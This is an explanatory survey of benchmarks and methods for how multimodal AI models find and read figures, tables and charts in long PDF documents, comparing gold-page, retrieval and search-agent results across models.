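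The five-page versions help separate reading from finding because they leave little to search. GPT-4o-mini got only 43% of the picture needles right at that length, so its main problem was either misreading the pictures or failing to connect them with their labels, rather than the length of the document. Nova Lite got 84% right, so it could usually read the pictures and connect them with their labels.

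The fairest comparison for length is between 25 and 200 pages, because the shorter versions don't include the numbered animals and objects. Over that range, Nova Lite fell from 61% to 37% on picture needles. The kinds of needle were the same and the page images were no less sharp, so Nova Lite probably did worse because it failed to find the needle. Position made little difference in these tests, although Nova Lite did slightly worse on picture needles in the middle of a document.

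Huybrechts and colleagues suggest that the number of visual tokens per page explains some of the differences between models. Nova Lite used 1,626 tokens per page and Gemini used 258. More tokens may preserve small print better, which would fit Nova Lite's lead on text needles. Gemini was slightly ahead on picture needles from 25 pages up, possibly because a picture of a basketball remains recognizable with few tokens and the shorter input is easier to search. But the models also differ in training and design, so this comparison is not enough to establish that token counts caused the differences.

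A program scores the answers, so no human judges are needed. It converts each answer to lower case and looks for the expected word, or for any of a list of accepted alternatives if the needle is a picture. This can be too generous, because an answer that lists several guesses passes if one of them is right. If the program ignores word boundaries, it would also find "hat", one of the expected answers, inside "that". Few of the expected words are so short, so this probably has little effect on the totals.

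All three models were small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how a leading 2026 model would do. Gemini now uses more than twice as many tokens per PDF page by default as it did in this test, and the main APIs now accept 200 pages. On extracted text, the strongest current models probably make very few errors, given Astra's results on the harder MRCR test. For pictures in long documents, Document Haystack is more useful as a test method than as a ranking of models.

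### What a planted detail can and cannot show

The main advantage of planting a needle is that a tester can keep the question and the picture the same and vary only the length of the document or the position of the needle. This is impossible with a figure that was already in the document. The answer is also newly invented, so the model cannot have memorised it from its training data. It can still guess the answer, for example by naming a common sport such as basketball when asked for the secret sport.

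*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that a planted sentence contains little information, that it is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that the task is too artificial to represent real ones. The same objections apply to pictures. A model might notice a basketball in a financial report simply because it looks out of place, whereas the drawing of compound 14 belongs in its chapter and looks like every other drawing there.

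A planted picture is also easy to read. Document Haystack requires a model to tell a dog from a cat, while the thesis question depends on whether a chlorine atom is two or three corners away from the OH group. A perfect score on the planted basketball would show that a model can find a labelled picture in 200 pages, but not that it can read a molecule.

The planted tests contain distractors, but these are easier to rule out than the ones in a thesis. The 25 needles in a financial report all have the same form, but each has a unique label. A thesis may contain more than one compound labelled 14, and the molecules may differ by one atom. MRCR comes closer to this with its near-identical poems, but it uses only text.

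Wang and colleagues checked whether needle scores predict performance on other long tasks, such as summarising a report or answering questions about a real PDF. They ranked 46 models on each task and compared the rankings with a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. No needle task gave a ranking that was consistently close to the others. The measure was below 0.8 when the counting and reasoning tasks were compared with several other kinds of task, and it was especially low for Visual Haystacks.

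Needle tests still have some value. On the hardest ones, most models were close to guessing, so chance decided much of the ranking, which therefore could not closely match rankings from other tests. The simplest task, finding one needle in unrelated text, predicted the other results better than the more elaborate needle tasks did. The best predictor overall was a set of questions about real long documents with nothing planted in them.

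## Finding and reading evidence in real long documents

A question about a real figure avoids the artificial look of a planted basketball. The tester can't move the figure around the document, but can still separate most finding errors from reading errors by choosing which pages the model receives.

Suppose human annotators have marked page 87 as the gold page for the question about compound 14. The tester asks the question four times: with no document, with page 87 alone, with the few pages a retrieval program ranks most relevant, and with all 200 pages of the thesis. A correct answer without the document must come from a guess or the training data. A wrong answer with page 87 alone means the model misread the page or reasoned badly about it. If the model is right with page 87 alone but usually wrong with the whole thesis, adding the other 199 pages caused the errors.

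Over many questions, two subtractions give the size of each problem, where $A$ is the accuracy in percent:

$$\text{reading loss} = 100 - A_{\text{gold}} \qquad \text{search loss} = A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{all}}$$

A model that scores 80% when given only the pages containing the evidence and 70% when given whole documents loses 20 points to reading and 10 to search. A model that reads perfectly but misses the right page 30% of the time would also score 70% on whole documents, so that score alone can't separate reading errors from search errors.

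Neither subtraction fully separates finding from reading. The reading loss includes failures to pick the right molecule out of the dozen on the page, and extra pages may cause a model to misread a page it has found.

### MMLongBench-Doc and LongDocURL

*MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early gold-page comparison for long PDFs. Its 1,082 questions cover 135 documents, which average 47.5 pages. Ten annotators wrote or edited the questions and recorded the pages and the kind of evidence each answer depends on. About a third of the questions need several pages, and a fifth have no answer in the document. The team also removed 94 questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document.

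GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 42.8% with whole documents. Human experts scored 65.8% on a subset of the questions. When the team supplied only the pages containing the evidence, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 points but still reached only about 40%. GPT-4o gained about 10 points, so document length did not cause most of its errors. In a sample of 72 wrong answers from GPT-4o, the team attributed 33% to invented evidence and 28% to misperception, mostly of visual content. Another 10% were errors by the program that shortened GPT-4o's answers for scoring.

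Deng and colleagues introduced LongDocURL soon afterwards. It has 2,325 questions on 396 documents of 51 to 149 pages. *VLD-RAG* (2026) describes three kinds of task in it: understanding (extracting information), reasoning (counting, calculating and comparing) and locating (relating one element of the document to another). Language models generated the questions and people checked them.

In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) ran both tests with the same models and the official scoring programs. The table gives the accuracy they measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in percent.

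| What the model received | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF file | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| All pages as images | 47.7 | 36.0 |
| All text, with table structure preserved | 48.0 | 58.2 |
| Five retrieved page images | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| Pages, figures and tables it chose to open, as a search agent | 62.5 | 65.9 |

The low scores for whole PDFs on LongDocURL come mostly from the API's limits. Accuracy with the PDF file fell by 42.6 points between documents of 50–75 pages and those of 125–150 pages, mainly because requests over the API's size limit failed and counted as wrong. The API also accepted at most 100 images per request, so the team had to combine pages of longer documents into shared images, which reduced the detail per page. Over the same range of lengths, accuracy with retrieved pages or the search agent varied by no more than 5 points. A drop in accuracy on longer documents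 can therefore reflect upload limits that have since changed.

The agent's 62.5% on MMLongBench-Doc is close to the human score. The *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* lists a best score of 61.9. Ak and colleagues cite 67.6% for DocLens, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but under its own scoring rules. None of these results comes from a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

At this level, errors in the answer key start to matter. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations, and *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) independently changed 251 questions or answers and removed 16. A strong model loses credit for correct answers because of these errors, while a weak model would get most of the affected questions wrong anyway. The original scoring program also compares answers as text, so it rejects "1,358,000" when the key has "1358000".

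Replacing that program with a model grader raises scores. The agent system SimpleDoc had a published score of 72.3% on LongDocURL, assigned by a model grader. When Ak and colleagues reran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the official scorer, it got 63.4%. The change of model may explain part of the difference. Even so, a gap of a few points between scores from different papers is weak evidence that one system is better.

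For questions about pictures, the evidence labels are a bigger problem than the scoring. MMLongBench-Doc marks the kind of evidence for each question, but according to Zhang, 231 of the "chart" and "figure" questions, about half, can be answered from the text layer because the number is printed as text that extraction picks up. These questions therefore don't necessarily test whether a model can read pictures. The estimate is rough, since a model assigned the labels behind it in a single pass and nobody verified them.

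### VELD-QA

Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers in *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* and found that newer tests increasingly check the evidence as well as the answer. Of these tests, VELD-QA (Sourati and colleagues, October 2026) is the most useful here because it applies the gold-page comparison to recent models on a large scale.

People wrote all 15,000 questions, which cover 5,859 PDFs with 372,445 pages. A third of the questions are about charts, a third about tables, and a third about "complex layouts", meaning pages that mix text with visual elements. The chart questions use single-page files. The other 10,000 questions use documents that average 102 pages, the longest being 1,798. Typically, about one page in 60 is a gold page.

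Sourati and colleagues tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions. A model grader compared each answer with the reference answer and gave half credit for partly correct answers. A second grader from another company regraded 3,323 of the answers and gave the same mark to 88.9% of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No document | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
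| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

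The scores without a document come largely from chart questions with two possible answers, which a model can guess. On table questions, no model scored more than 4.2% without a document.

Claude Opus 5.5 lost 18.3 points when given the right pages and only 2.6 more when it had to work through the whole document. For GPT-6 Astra, the losses were 19.8 and 4.8 points. The strongest models therefore lost several times as many points to reading and reasoning as to search. MUSE Glimmer, an open model from Meta, had more trouble with search on long files. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the right pages but lost more than 20 points when it had to process every page.

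These averages understate how hard search is because they include single-page chart files, where page search cannot fail. Charts make up a little over a quarter of the test. If none of the search loss comes from charts, Opus loses about 3.6 points to search on the multi-page documents when given all pages and nearly 10 when given three retrieved pages.

The comparison between retrieved pages and all pages is also slightly unfair to the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models received pages chosen by ColPali, while the others received pages chosen by ColQwen2, a better retrieval program.

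The team then split the questions by whether the three retrieved pages included every gold page. When at least one was missing, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points lower than with the gold pages alone. They scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when none was missing. Only 153 of the 1,039 questions had a missing gold page, but they account for more than half of the accuracy these models lost.

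Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when it had every page needed to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. One or two extra pages were enough to impair its reading. A correct page reference in a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Longer documents and scattered evidence

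The gold pages also make it possible to test retrieval without an answering model. The table shows the percentage of gold pages that each program ranked in its top three, excluding the single-page chart files. ColQwen2 and ColPali compare the question with page images, and E5 compares it with the extracted text.

| | All | One gold page | Two or more | Up to 20 pages | 21–100 pages | 101–300 pages |
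|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColQwen2 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| ColPali | 82.9 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 78.9 |
| E5 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 46.8 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 53.0 |

Longer documents hurt the text program most. The two image programs are hurt more by scattered evidence than by length, and each loses at least 15 points when a question has several gold pages. This is partly because the top three pages cannot include all the evidence for a question with four gold pages. Returning ten pages instead of three brings both image programs to about 95%, but it also gives the answering model more distracting material.

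The benefit of sending the whole document also shrinks with length. On documents of up to 100 pages, the three strongest models scored 5 to 8 points higher with all pages than with three retrieved pages. On longer documents, the gain was only 1.6 to 3.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 11.5 points worse on documents of more than 100 pages. On *XL-DocBench* (2026), where the documents average 297 pages, the best system reached only 44.0%.

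The "all pages" results do not show how a model handles a long thesis in one request, because Sourati and colleagues sent only files of up to eight pages whole and split longer ones into batches. The model took findings from each batch and combined them into an answer. Batching probably protects the model from some effects of a very long input, but a detail it overlooks in a batch cannot reach the final answer.

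### The right page and the wrong answer

Tables were the hardest task for every model. With the gold pages, the best score was 76.0% on tables and 88.9% on complex layouts. To test whether reading the tables was the difficulty, the team gave models the same gold pages along with worksheets in which annotators had typed out the tables by hand. A model that had already read the page perfectly would gain nothing from the worksheets.

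With a typed version of the tables, GPT-5.4 gained 13.2 points on table questions overall. On tables from financial reports, its score rose 40.8 points, from 27.7% to 68.5%. It was given the page both times, so page search does not explain the gain. On tables from academic documents, it gained only 5.7 points. The typed version may help so much more with financial tables because they are often dense.

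However, the worksheets also indicate where on the page to look, because they contain the tables that the annotators had selected for the question. Some of the gain may come from this hint. Even with the typed tables, the model failed to answer nearly a third of the financial questions correctly, so misread characters do not explain all the failures.

For a chemistry thesis, the results on academic documents matter more. On complex layouts in these documents, the nine models averaged 64.0% with the gold pages and 63.7% with retrieved pages. They lost only 0.3 points to retrieval, but over a third of the credit to reading and reasoning. In financial and business reports, the same models scored 87.2% on complex layouts with the gold pages and lost about 10 points to retrieval.

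### Systems that search in several steps

More complex systems can rank pages several times, follow a document's outline, or have several models check one another. Sourati and colleagues compared six of these systems, all running on GPT-5.4, with a simple system that retrieved three pages once and scored 74.4%. The table shows how far each system's score was from that, in percentage points.

| | All questions | Charts | Tables | Complex layouts |
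|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages | +4.5 | −1.6 | +10.2 | +5.2 |
| SimpleDoc | +3.5 | +1.9 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| MDocAgent | +2.2 | −1.3 | +8.4 | −0.1 |
| DocLens | +2.1 | −1.5 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| LAD-RAG | +1.3 | −1.0 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| All pages | −2.0 | −6.6 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| DocAgent | −4.5 | −8.6 | +0.7 | −5.2 |
| MADQA's text-search agent | −12.9 | −26.5 | −0.7 | −10.4 |

Almost all the gains are on tables, and those of DocLens and LAD-RAG are small enough to be chance. SimpleDoc, the best system, cost 20 times as much per question as simple retrieval, mostly because a model had to summarise every page in advance. DocLens cost 66 times as much. MADQA's agent searches the text of the pages, so it misses values that appear only in a plotted chart and would miss compound 14 for the same reason.

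The chart column also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. For a chart question, gold-page input and simple retrieval supply the same single page with the same prompt, yet their scores differ by 1.6 points. The 6.6-point loss with all pages cannot be due to length, because these files have only one page. It probably comes from a difference in how that condition was run, so the all-pages score for GPT-5.4 may be too low.

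### How much of this applies to figures

VELD-QA contains few questions like the one about compound 14. Figures, as opposed to charts and tables, are evidence for 414 questions, which make up 8.3% of the 5,000 complex-layout questions and under 3% of the whole collection. The scores above mix these questions with many others, so a model could read drawings poorly and still score well. The chart questions require models to read pictures, but they involve no search.

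The documents are also cleaner than the thesis. They are digitally produced English PDFs, and the team excluded files that were mostly images. A scanned, hand-drawn molecule is probably harder to find and read. The 81.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore best treated as its accuracy on ordinary report pages, and its accuracy on a drawing could be far lower.

### Tracing failures one change at a time

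*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) extends the gold-page method. The researchers distinguish three places where a system can fail: representation (the form in which a page reaches the model), selection (which pages reach it) and reasoning (what the model does with them). They changed one at a time and kept the others fixed. Most experiments used MMLongBench-Doc and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the researchers repeated some with LongDocURL and Google's Gemma 3.

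To test representation, they supplied the gold pages in different forms. In this table, a parser is a program that converts a page image into structured text. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Form of the gold pages | Charts, MMLongBench-Doc | Figures, MMLongBench-Doc | Figures, LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text layer | 18.5 | 15.5 | 62.5 |
| Parser text | 19.1 | 23.8 | 65.7 |
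| Page image | 43.3 | 40.3 | 65.2 |
| Page image and parser text | 45.5 | 44.8 | 73.4 |

One page in the test consisted of a single chart, which the parser replaced with an empty image tag. The model declined to answer from the text but read the correct value, 21%, from the page image.

On LongDocURL, the model answered 62.5% of the figure questions from the text layer alone, so a high score on those questions is poor evidence that a model can read figures. MMLongBench-Doc is a better test, because Qwen3-VL-8B answered fewer than one in five of its chart and figure questions from text alone, although Zhang judged about half of them answerable that way. Zhang's labels may be too generous, or a small model may be unable to tell which number belongs to which bar once the text has lost its layout. Some of the documents are also scans with no usable text layer.

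When the model received only page images, using sharper ones (744 visual tokens per page instead of 285) raised accuracy from 34.3% to 48.3% on charts and from 38.3% to 43.8% on figures.

To test selection, the researchers took questions with several gold pages and removed one. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 18.5% when they removed the page that a retrieval program ranked lowest, and to 15.9% when they removed the one it ranked highest. They also tried keeping every gold page and adding other pages from the same document. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2% as the number of added pages rose to 18, and the first three caused more than half of the drop. Those three pages turned 13.3% of all answers from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. A user who adds or removes a few pages may thus get a different answer even though the relevant figure was included both times.

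These results agree with VELD-QA on the main points. Models do much worse when a gold page is missing, and they still make many errors when they have all the gold pages. Both studies also find that extra pages can make a model misread the right one. This effect was large for Gemini 2.5, moderate for Qwen3-VL-8B, and small for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The Qwen3-VL-8B results probably understate how well a leading chatbot would do.

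Combining evidence is also difficult. One version of Qwen3-VL scored 21.9 points lower on questions that needed several pieces of evidence than on those that needed one. For a version 16 times as large, the gap was 24.5 points. Larger versions did better on both kinds of question, but the gap stayed about the same. One question required calculating a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation from two financial statements. The two smallest versions copied the operating income from the first statement. The next size up also used the second statement but added items that did not belong in the sum, and only the largest got it right. Relating a molecule on page 87 to a definition of "R" on page 12 also requires combining evidence.

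The last experiments concern when a model declines to answer. One question was which YouTube video a slide deck used, although the deck used none. A slide showed a man with stacks of money, and Qwen3-VL-8B replied that the video was a clip from the series *Breaking Bad*. When the researchers told the model to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence was missing, it declined 74.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 45.5%. But it also declined 27.7% of the answerable ones, up from 6.2%. The rate was highest for answerable questions about figures, at 35.5%.

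Telling the model to reason step by step before deciding improved both results, to 85.5% and 19.9%. The same instruction barely helped Gemma 3. A user who adds "say so if the figure is not there" to a question will probably get fewer invented answers, but may also be told that a figure is missing when it is in the text the model was given.

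## Page retrieval and search agents

A retrieval program can rank the 200 pages of the thesis and pass only the top few to the model, or a search agent can look through the document in several steps, deciding after each one what to open next. Both methods can save tokens because the model does not have to process every page to answer a question about one of them, but both can also discard page 87 before the model has examined it closely.

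### Searching the words

Text retrieval compares the question with the words on each page. A classic formula, BM25, ranks a page higher the more often the question's words occur on it, and gives rare words more weight. Newer programs turn the question and each passage into vectors, so a passage about "substituted phenols" can match a question about chlorophenol.

Neither method helps much when the words around a figure have little to do with the question. Suppose the caption on page 87 reads "Scheme 4. Phenols used in the kinetic study", and the user asks for the structure of compound 14. The caption doesn't contain "structure", "compound" or "14". Page 140 gives the melting point of compound 14 and page 152 gives its yield, so a keyword search ranks both above page 87. A vector-based program has the same problem because nothing in the question suggests phenols or kinetics.

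A common set-up treats figures and tables as noise and removes them before indexing, according to *ColPali* (2024), the paper that introduced a visual retrieval program of the same name. The researchers tested two fixes on 500 questions about scientific figures. One was to run OCR on the figures, and the other was to have Claude 3 Sonnet describe each one in words. A system scores 100 if it always ranks the right page first. It gets half credit for a question if the right page is third, and none if that page is outside the top five. The systems with OCR scored about 31, and those with descriptions scored 36 to 40.

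The model writes descriptions before anyone has asked a question, so they can leave out the detail a user later asks about. For example, "A scheme showing twelve substituted phenols" accurately describes page 87 but does not mention the number 14.

### Matching the question to page images

ColPali scored 79.1 on the same questions, nearly twice as much as the best text system. It skips text extraction altogether. A small vision-language model, retrained on about 119,000 pairs of questions and pages, turns each page image into 1,024 patch vectors and each question into one vector per token. All the vectors have 128 numbers. To compare two of them, the program takes their dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The score of page $p$ for question $q$ is

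$$s(q,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \max_{1 \le j \le N_p} \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}_j$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th question token and $\mathbf{p}_j$ that of the $j$-th patch. In other words, the program finds the best-matching patch for every token and adds up these best matches.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the question has three tokens and page 87 has three patches.

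| Question token | Patch with a molecule | Patch with the label "14" | Blank margin | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drawing" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| "compound" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "14" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Page 87 scores 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.1. A page of text that mentions a compound and a reaction time of 14 hours might have best matches of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of 1.3. The text page matches "14" almost as well as page 87 does, but it has nothing that looks like a drawing.

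The formula matches each token to a patch independently, which is a weakness when searching a thesis. A page with a molecule at the top and the page number 14 at the bottom could score about as well as page 87. The patch vectors contain some information about their surroundings, but the formula doesn't check whether the 14 belongs to the molecule. If forty pages of the thesis show numbered structures, ColPali will probably find those forty more reliably than it will pick the right one among them. The 500-question test was easier in this respect if its figures came from many different papers.

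Image resolution matters for search as well as for reading. If ColPali's 1,024 patches form a 32 by 32 grid, each covers about 6.6 by 9.3 mm of an A4 page. A version with half as many patches scored 24.8 points lower on average over ten sets of questions. The patch vectors take up about 258 KB a page, or 52 MB for the whole thesis, but comparing a question with 1,000 stored pages takes only about a millisecond.

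Visual retrieval also beat text retrieval on whole documents in tests by Sourati and colleagues. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *DocPilot*. On MMLongBench-Doc, BM25 placed 48.5% of the gold pages in its top five results, while the visual retriever ColQwen2.5 placed 74.8%. Retrieving ten pages instead of five raised ColQwen2.5's share to 83.9%.

Searching one thesis is much easier than searching a large collection. *MultiHaystack* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 747 questions and a collection of 46,260 items, made up of documents, photographs and videos. The evidence for each question is in a single item. E5-V, one of the best retrieval programs tested, ranked the right item first for 72.4% of the questions when the collection had 1,000 items and for 40.8% when it had all 46,260.

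GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the questions correctly when given the right item and 51.4% when given the top five items retrieved by E5-V. Those five included the right item for 66.0% of the questions. If GPT-5 had answered 80.9% of the questions where the right item was retrieved and none of the others, it would have scored 53.4%, so failed retrieval accounts for nearly all of the drop. But the programs retrieved whole items, so the test does not measure how well they would find a page within a document.

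### Agents that search, open and zoom

A search agent runs in a loop, so it can follow a cross-reference that a single round of retrieval cannot. It might search the thesis for "compound 14", find a sentence on page 140 that refers to Scheme 4, search for Scheme 4, open page 87, enlarge the drawing and stop when it has an answer it can support.

Published systems differ in how much of the search they leave to the model. MDocAgent runs a fixed sequence of steps. A text search and a visual search each supply their top pages, and several specialised models then work on them. *SimpleDoc* (2025) starts with a visual search, has a language model choose among the results using page summaries, and searches again if something is missing. Its answering prompt gives the model both page images and extracted text, and lets it reply that the document does not contain the answer or that the answer may be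 on pages not yet retrieved.

*DocLens* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) still reads every page, but it separates finding the relevant pages from answering the question. It gives a model all the page images with their OCR text and asks only which pages are relevant. It repeats this several times and keeps every page named at least once. A layout program then cuts out the figures and tables on those pages, the model drafts several answers, and a final step chooses among them. A cheaper model can choose the pages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash doing so and Gemini 2.5 Pro answering, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc was 67.1%, compared with 67.6% when Pro did both.

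The OCR text mattered even though the model could see the pages. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 87.3% of the gold pages instead of 97.3%. On a set of financial documents, many with dense newspaper-like layouts, it found 53.8% instead of 94.3%. General-purpose models apparently search text better than pictures, unlike ColPali, which was trained to match questions to page images. Running OCR on the thesis's scanned pages could therefore help a model find page 87, even though OCR does not recover the molecules.

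DocPilot gives the model the most freedom. Before any question arrives, a program extracts each page's text and layout and makes a thumbnail marked with the page number. The model then chooses among six actions: scanning the thumbnails for promising pages, extracting evidence from those pages, cropping or enlarging a figure, running a calculation, proposing an answer, and checking that answer against the evidence. If the check fails, the model keeps searching until it finds a supported answer or runs out of steps.

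The table shows how well each method found the gold pages of MMLongBench-Doc. Precision is the percentage of retrieved pages that were gold pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all the answers except those in the last row. For MDocAgent and SimpleDoc, Zhu and colleagues used only the page search and relied on DocLens for the remaining steps.

| Page search | Pages retrieved | Gold pages found (%) | Precision (%) | Correct answers (%) |
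|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDocAgent | 13.6 | 71.1 | 7.0 | 49.6 |
| SimpleDoc | 4.9 | 89.0 | 34.7 | 64.0 |
| DocLens | 3.5 | 97.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Gold pages given to DocLens | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| DocPilot | 3.0 | 91.8 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| DocPilot with GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 95.0 | 55.8 | 73.5 |

DocPilot found fewer gold pages than DocLens but answered more questions correctly, and it still did better when DocLens was given exactly the gold pages. Its advantage must therefore come from what it does after finding a page. DocPilot's first scan of the thumbnails found only 46 to 51% of the gold pages, depending on the model, and the third scan brought the total to 80 to 88%.

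Most of DocPilot's gain on figures comes from zooming. GPT-5.4 answered 58.6% of the figure questions when it read the page images directly and 71.4% as part of DocPilot. When Liang and colleagues removed the action that crops and enlarges, accuracy fell by 11.9 points on figures, almost all of that gain, and by 7.2 points on charts. They also trained two versions of a small model to run DocPilot. One practised the individual skills before training on complete searches, and the other trained only on complete searches. The first zoomed 1.46 times per question, twice as often as the second, and scored 2.3 points higher overall.

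DocPilot would still have trouble with the thesis. Its thumbnails are 512 pixels on a side, which is enough to recognise a page of molecules but probably not to read the number 14, so it might have to open many such pages. It also stores each full page at no more than 1,024 by 768 pixels. At that size, a 1 mm stereo wedge is about 3.4 pixels wide and the lines of a hashed wedge blur together, so zooming in would not help. Its test documents were also much shorter than the thesis.

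### Longer documents

*XL-DocBench* (August 2026), from Wuhan University and Microsoft, tests agents on documents as long as the thesis or longer. Half of its 1,519 questions come with more than 211 pages of documents, and the longest document set has 2,303 pages. Language models drafted the questions, and 194 experts checked them and marked the pages that support each answer. Nearly three quarters of the questions require information from more than one page.

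The scores are low partly because, after experts approved 2,104 questions, the researchers removed those that were too easy. If the best system had answered all 585 removed questions correctly, it would have scored about 60% instead of 44.0%.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which ran in all five set-ups. DeepRead is an agent that uses a document's structure to guide its search. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the other two columns and the number of unanswerable questions (218).

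| What GPT-5.4 worked with | All questions (%) | Answerable (%) | Unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All page images | 26.9 | 24 | 44.9 |
| OCR text of all pages | 37.3 | 32 | 70.6 |
| SimpleDoc | 44.0 | 41 | 60.7 |
| MDocAgent | 35.0 | 37 | 22.0 |
| DeepRead | 32.2 | 33 | 27.6 |

Every model tested with both OCR text and page images scored higher with OCR text. This is weak evidence about figures, because nearly two thirds of the questions need no table, chart or picture. Failed requests also counted as wrong answers, which may have lowered scores more for page images, which are bulkier.

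With GPT-5.4, SimpleDoc scored higher overall than plain OCR text, while MDocAgent and DeepRead scored lower. All three agents did at least slightly better than OCR text on questions that have an answer, and MDocAgent and DeepRead fell behind only because they so often answered questions that have none. With Claude Opus 4.6, DeepRead did worse than OCR text on both kinds of question and scored 13.5 points lower overall.

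The same agent can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On MMLongBench-Doc, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.4% when it read all the page images and 58.6% with SimpleDoc, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 58.1% to 56.6%. DocLens and DocPilot improved Gemini's accuracy both overall and on figures. Sourati and colleagues also found that some agents improved GPT-5.4's results and others worsened them.

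*XL-DocBench* offers almost no information about questions whose evidence is an image rather than a chart or table. Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi-K2.5 did best, each scoring 45.5% from OCR text. GPT-5.4 scored 36.4% from OCR text, 27.3% from page images and 9.1% with SimpleDoc, the best system overall. These percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 such questions, of which SimpleDoc got one right. Differences of two or three questions could easily be chance. Models that read only OCR text answered up to five of the 11 correctly, so the answers to those questions were either in the text or guessable.

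The evidence is better for charts because there were about 155 chart questions. SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 scored 45.8% on them, compared with 34.8% from OCR text and 28.4% from page images.

### The cost to abstention

GPT-5.4 was right on 70.6% of the unanswerable questions when it read OCR text, but on only 22.0% when used with MDocAgent. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model all exceeded 78% with OCR text. The researchers attribute MDocAgent's low score to partly relevant pages, which make the model more likely to answer. A search for a compound that is not in the thesis still returns the best-matching pages, and these will show other compounds with similar numbers.

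A high score on unanswerable questions can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would get 100%. When it read page images, GPT-5.2 had the test's highest score on unanswerable questions, 88.3%, but it answered only about 12% of the answerable ones correctly.

Agents can make a model better at abstaining. On the unanswerable questions of MMLongBench-Doc, DocPilot raised GPT-5.4 from 31.8% to 75.0%, and DocLens raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59.9% to 72.2%. Both check a draft answer before accepting it. When Zhu and colleagues removed this check from DocLens, the score fell to 68.2%, so the check explains part of the gain. SimpleDoc has an explicit option to decline, which may be why it lost only 10 points on XL-DocBench, while MDocAgent lost almost 50.

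### Choosing a method for a detail in a picture

The simplest method is to skip the search. If the user can find Scheme 4 in the list of figures, they can give the model page 87 alone, which removes the risk that a retrieval program will miss the page.

If the page is unknown and the model can accept every page as an image, sending all the pages is a good default with the strongest current models. Weaker models usually do better with a few retrieved pages.

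Visual retrieval is the better choice when a file or collection is too large to send. It should return about ten pages rather than three, because pages of numbered molecules look so much alike. Text retrieval is still useful alongside it for finding sentences that mention the figure.

An agent is worth its extra cost when the answer depends on several pages or on a detail that the model must enlarge to read. The agent should be able to view page images while it searches, but it doesn't have to be specialised. On 200 questions about collections of documents, Liang and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 86.7% and DocPilot scored 86.5%, both running on GPT-5.4, although DocPilot started with the relevant documents already selected.

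None of these shortcuts can establish that a detail is missing. If an agent opens five pages of a 200-page thesis and reports that the thesis has no compound 14, the compound could still be on one of the other 195 pages. To check, the user can upload the thesis in batches of page images and ask the same question about each batch.

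## Reading a figure once the page is found

Most research on how well chatbots read figures uses charts, partly because answers about charts are easy to check. Separate tests cover drawings of molecules.

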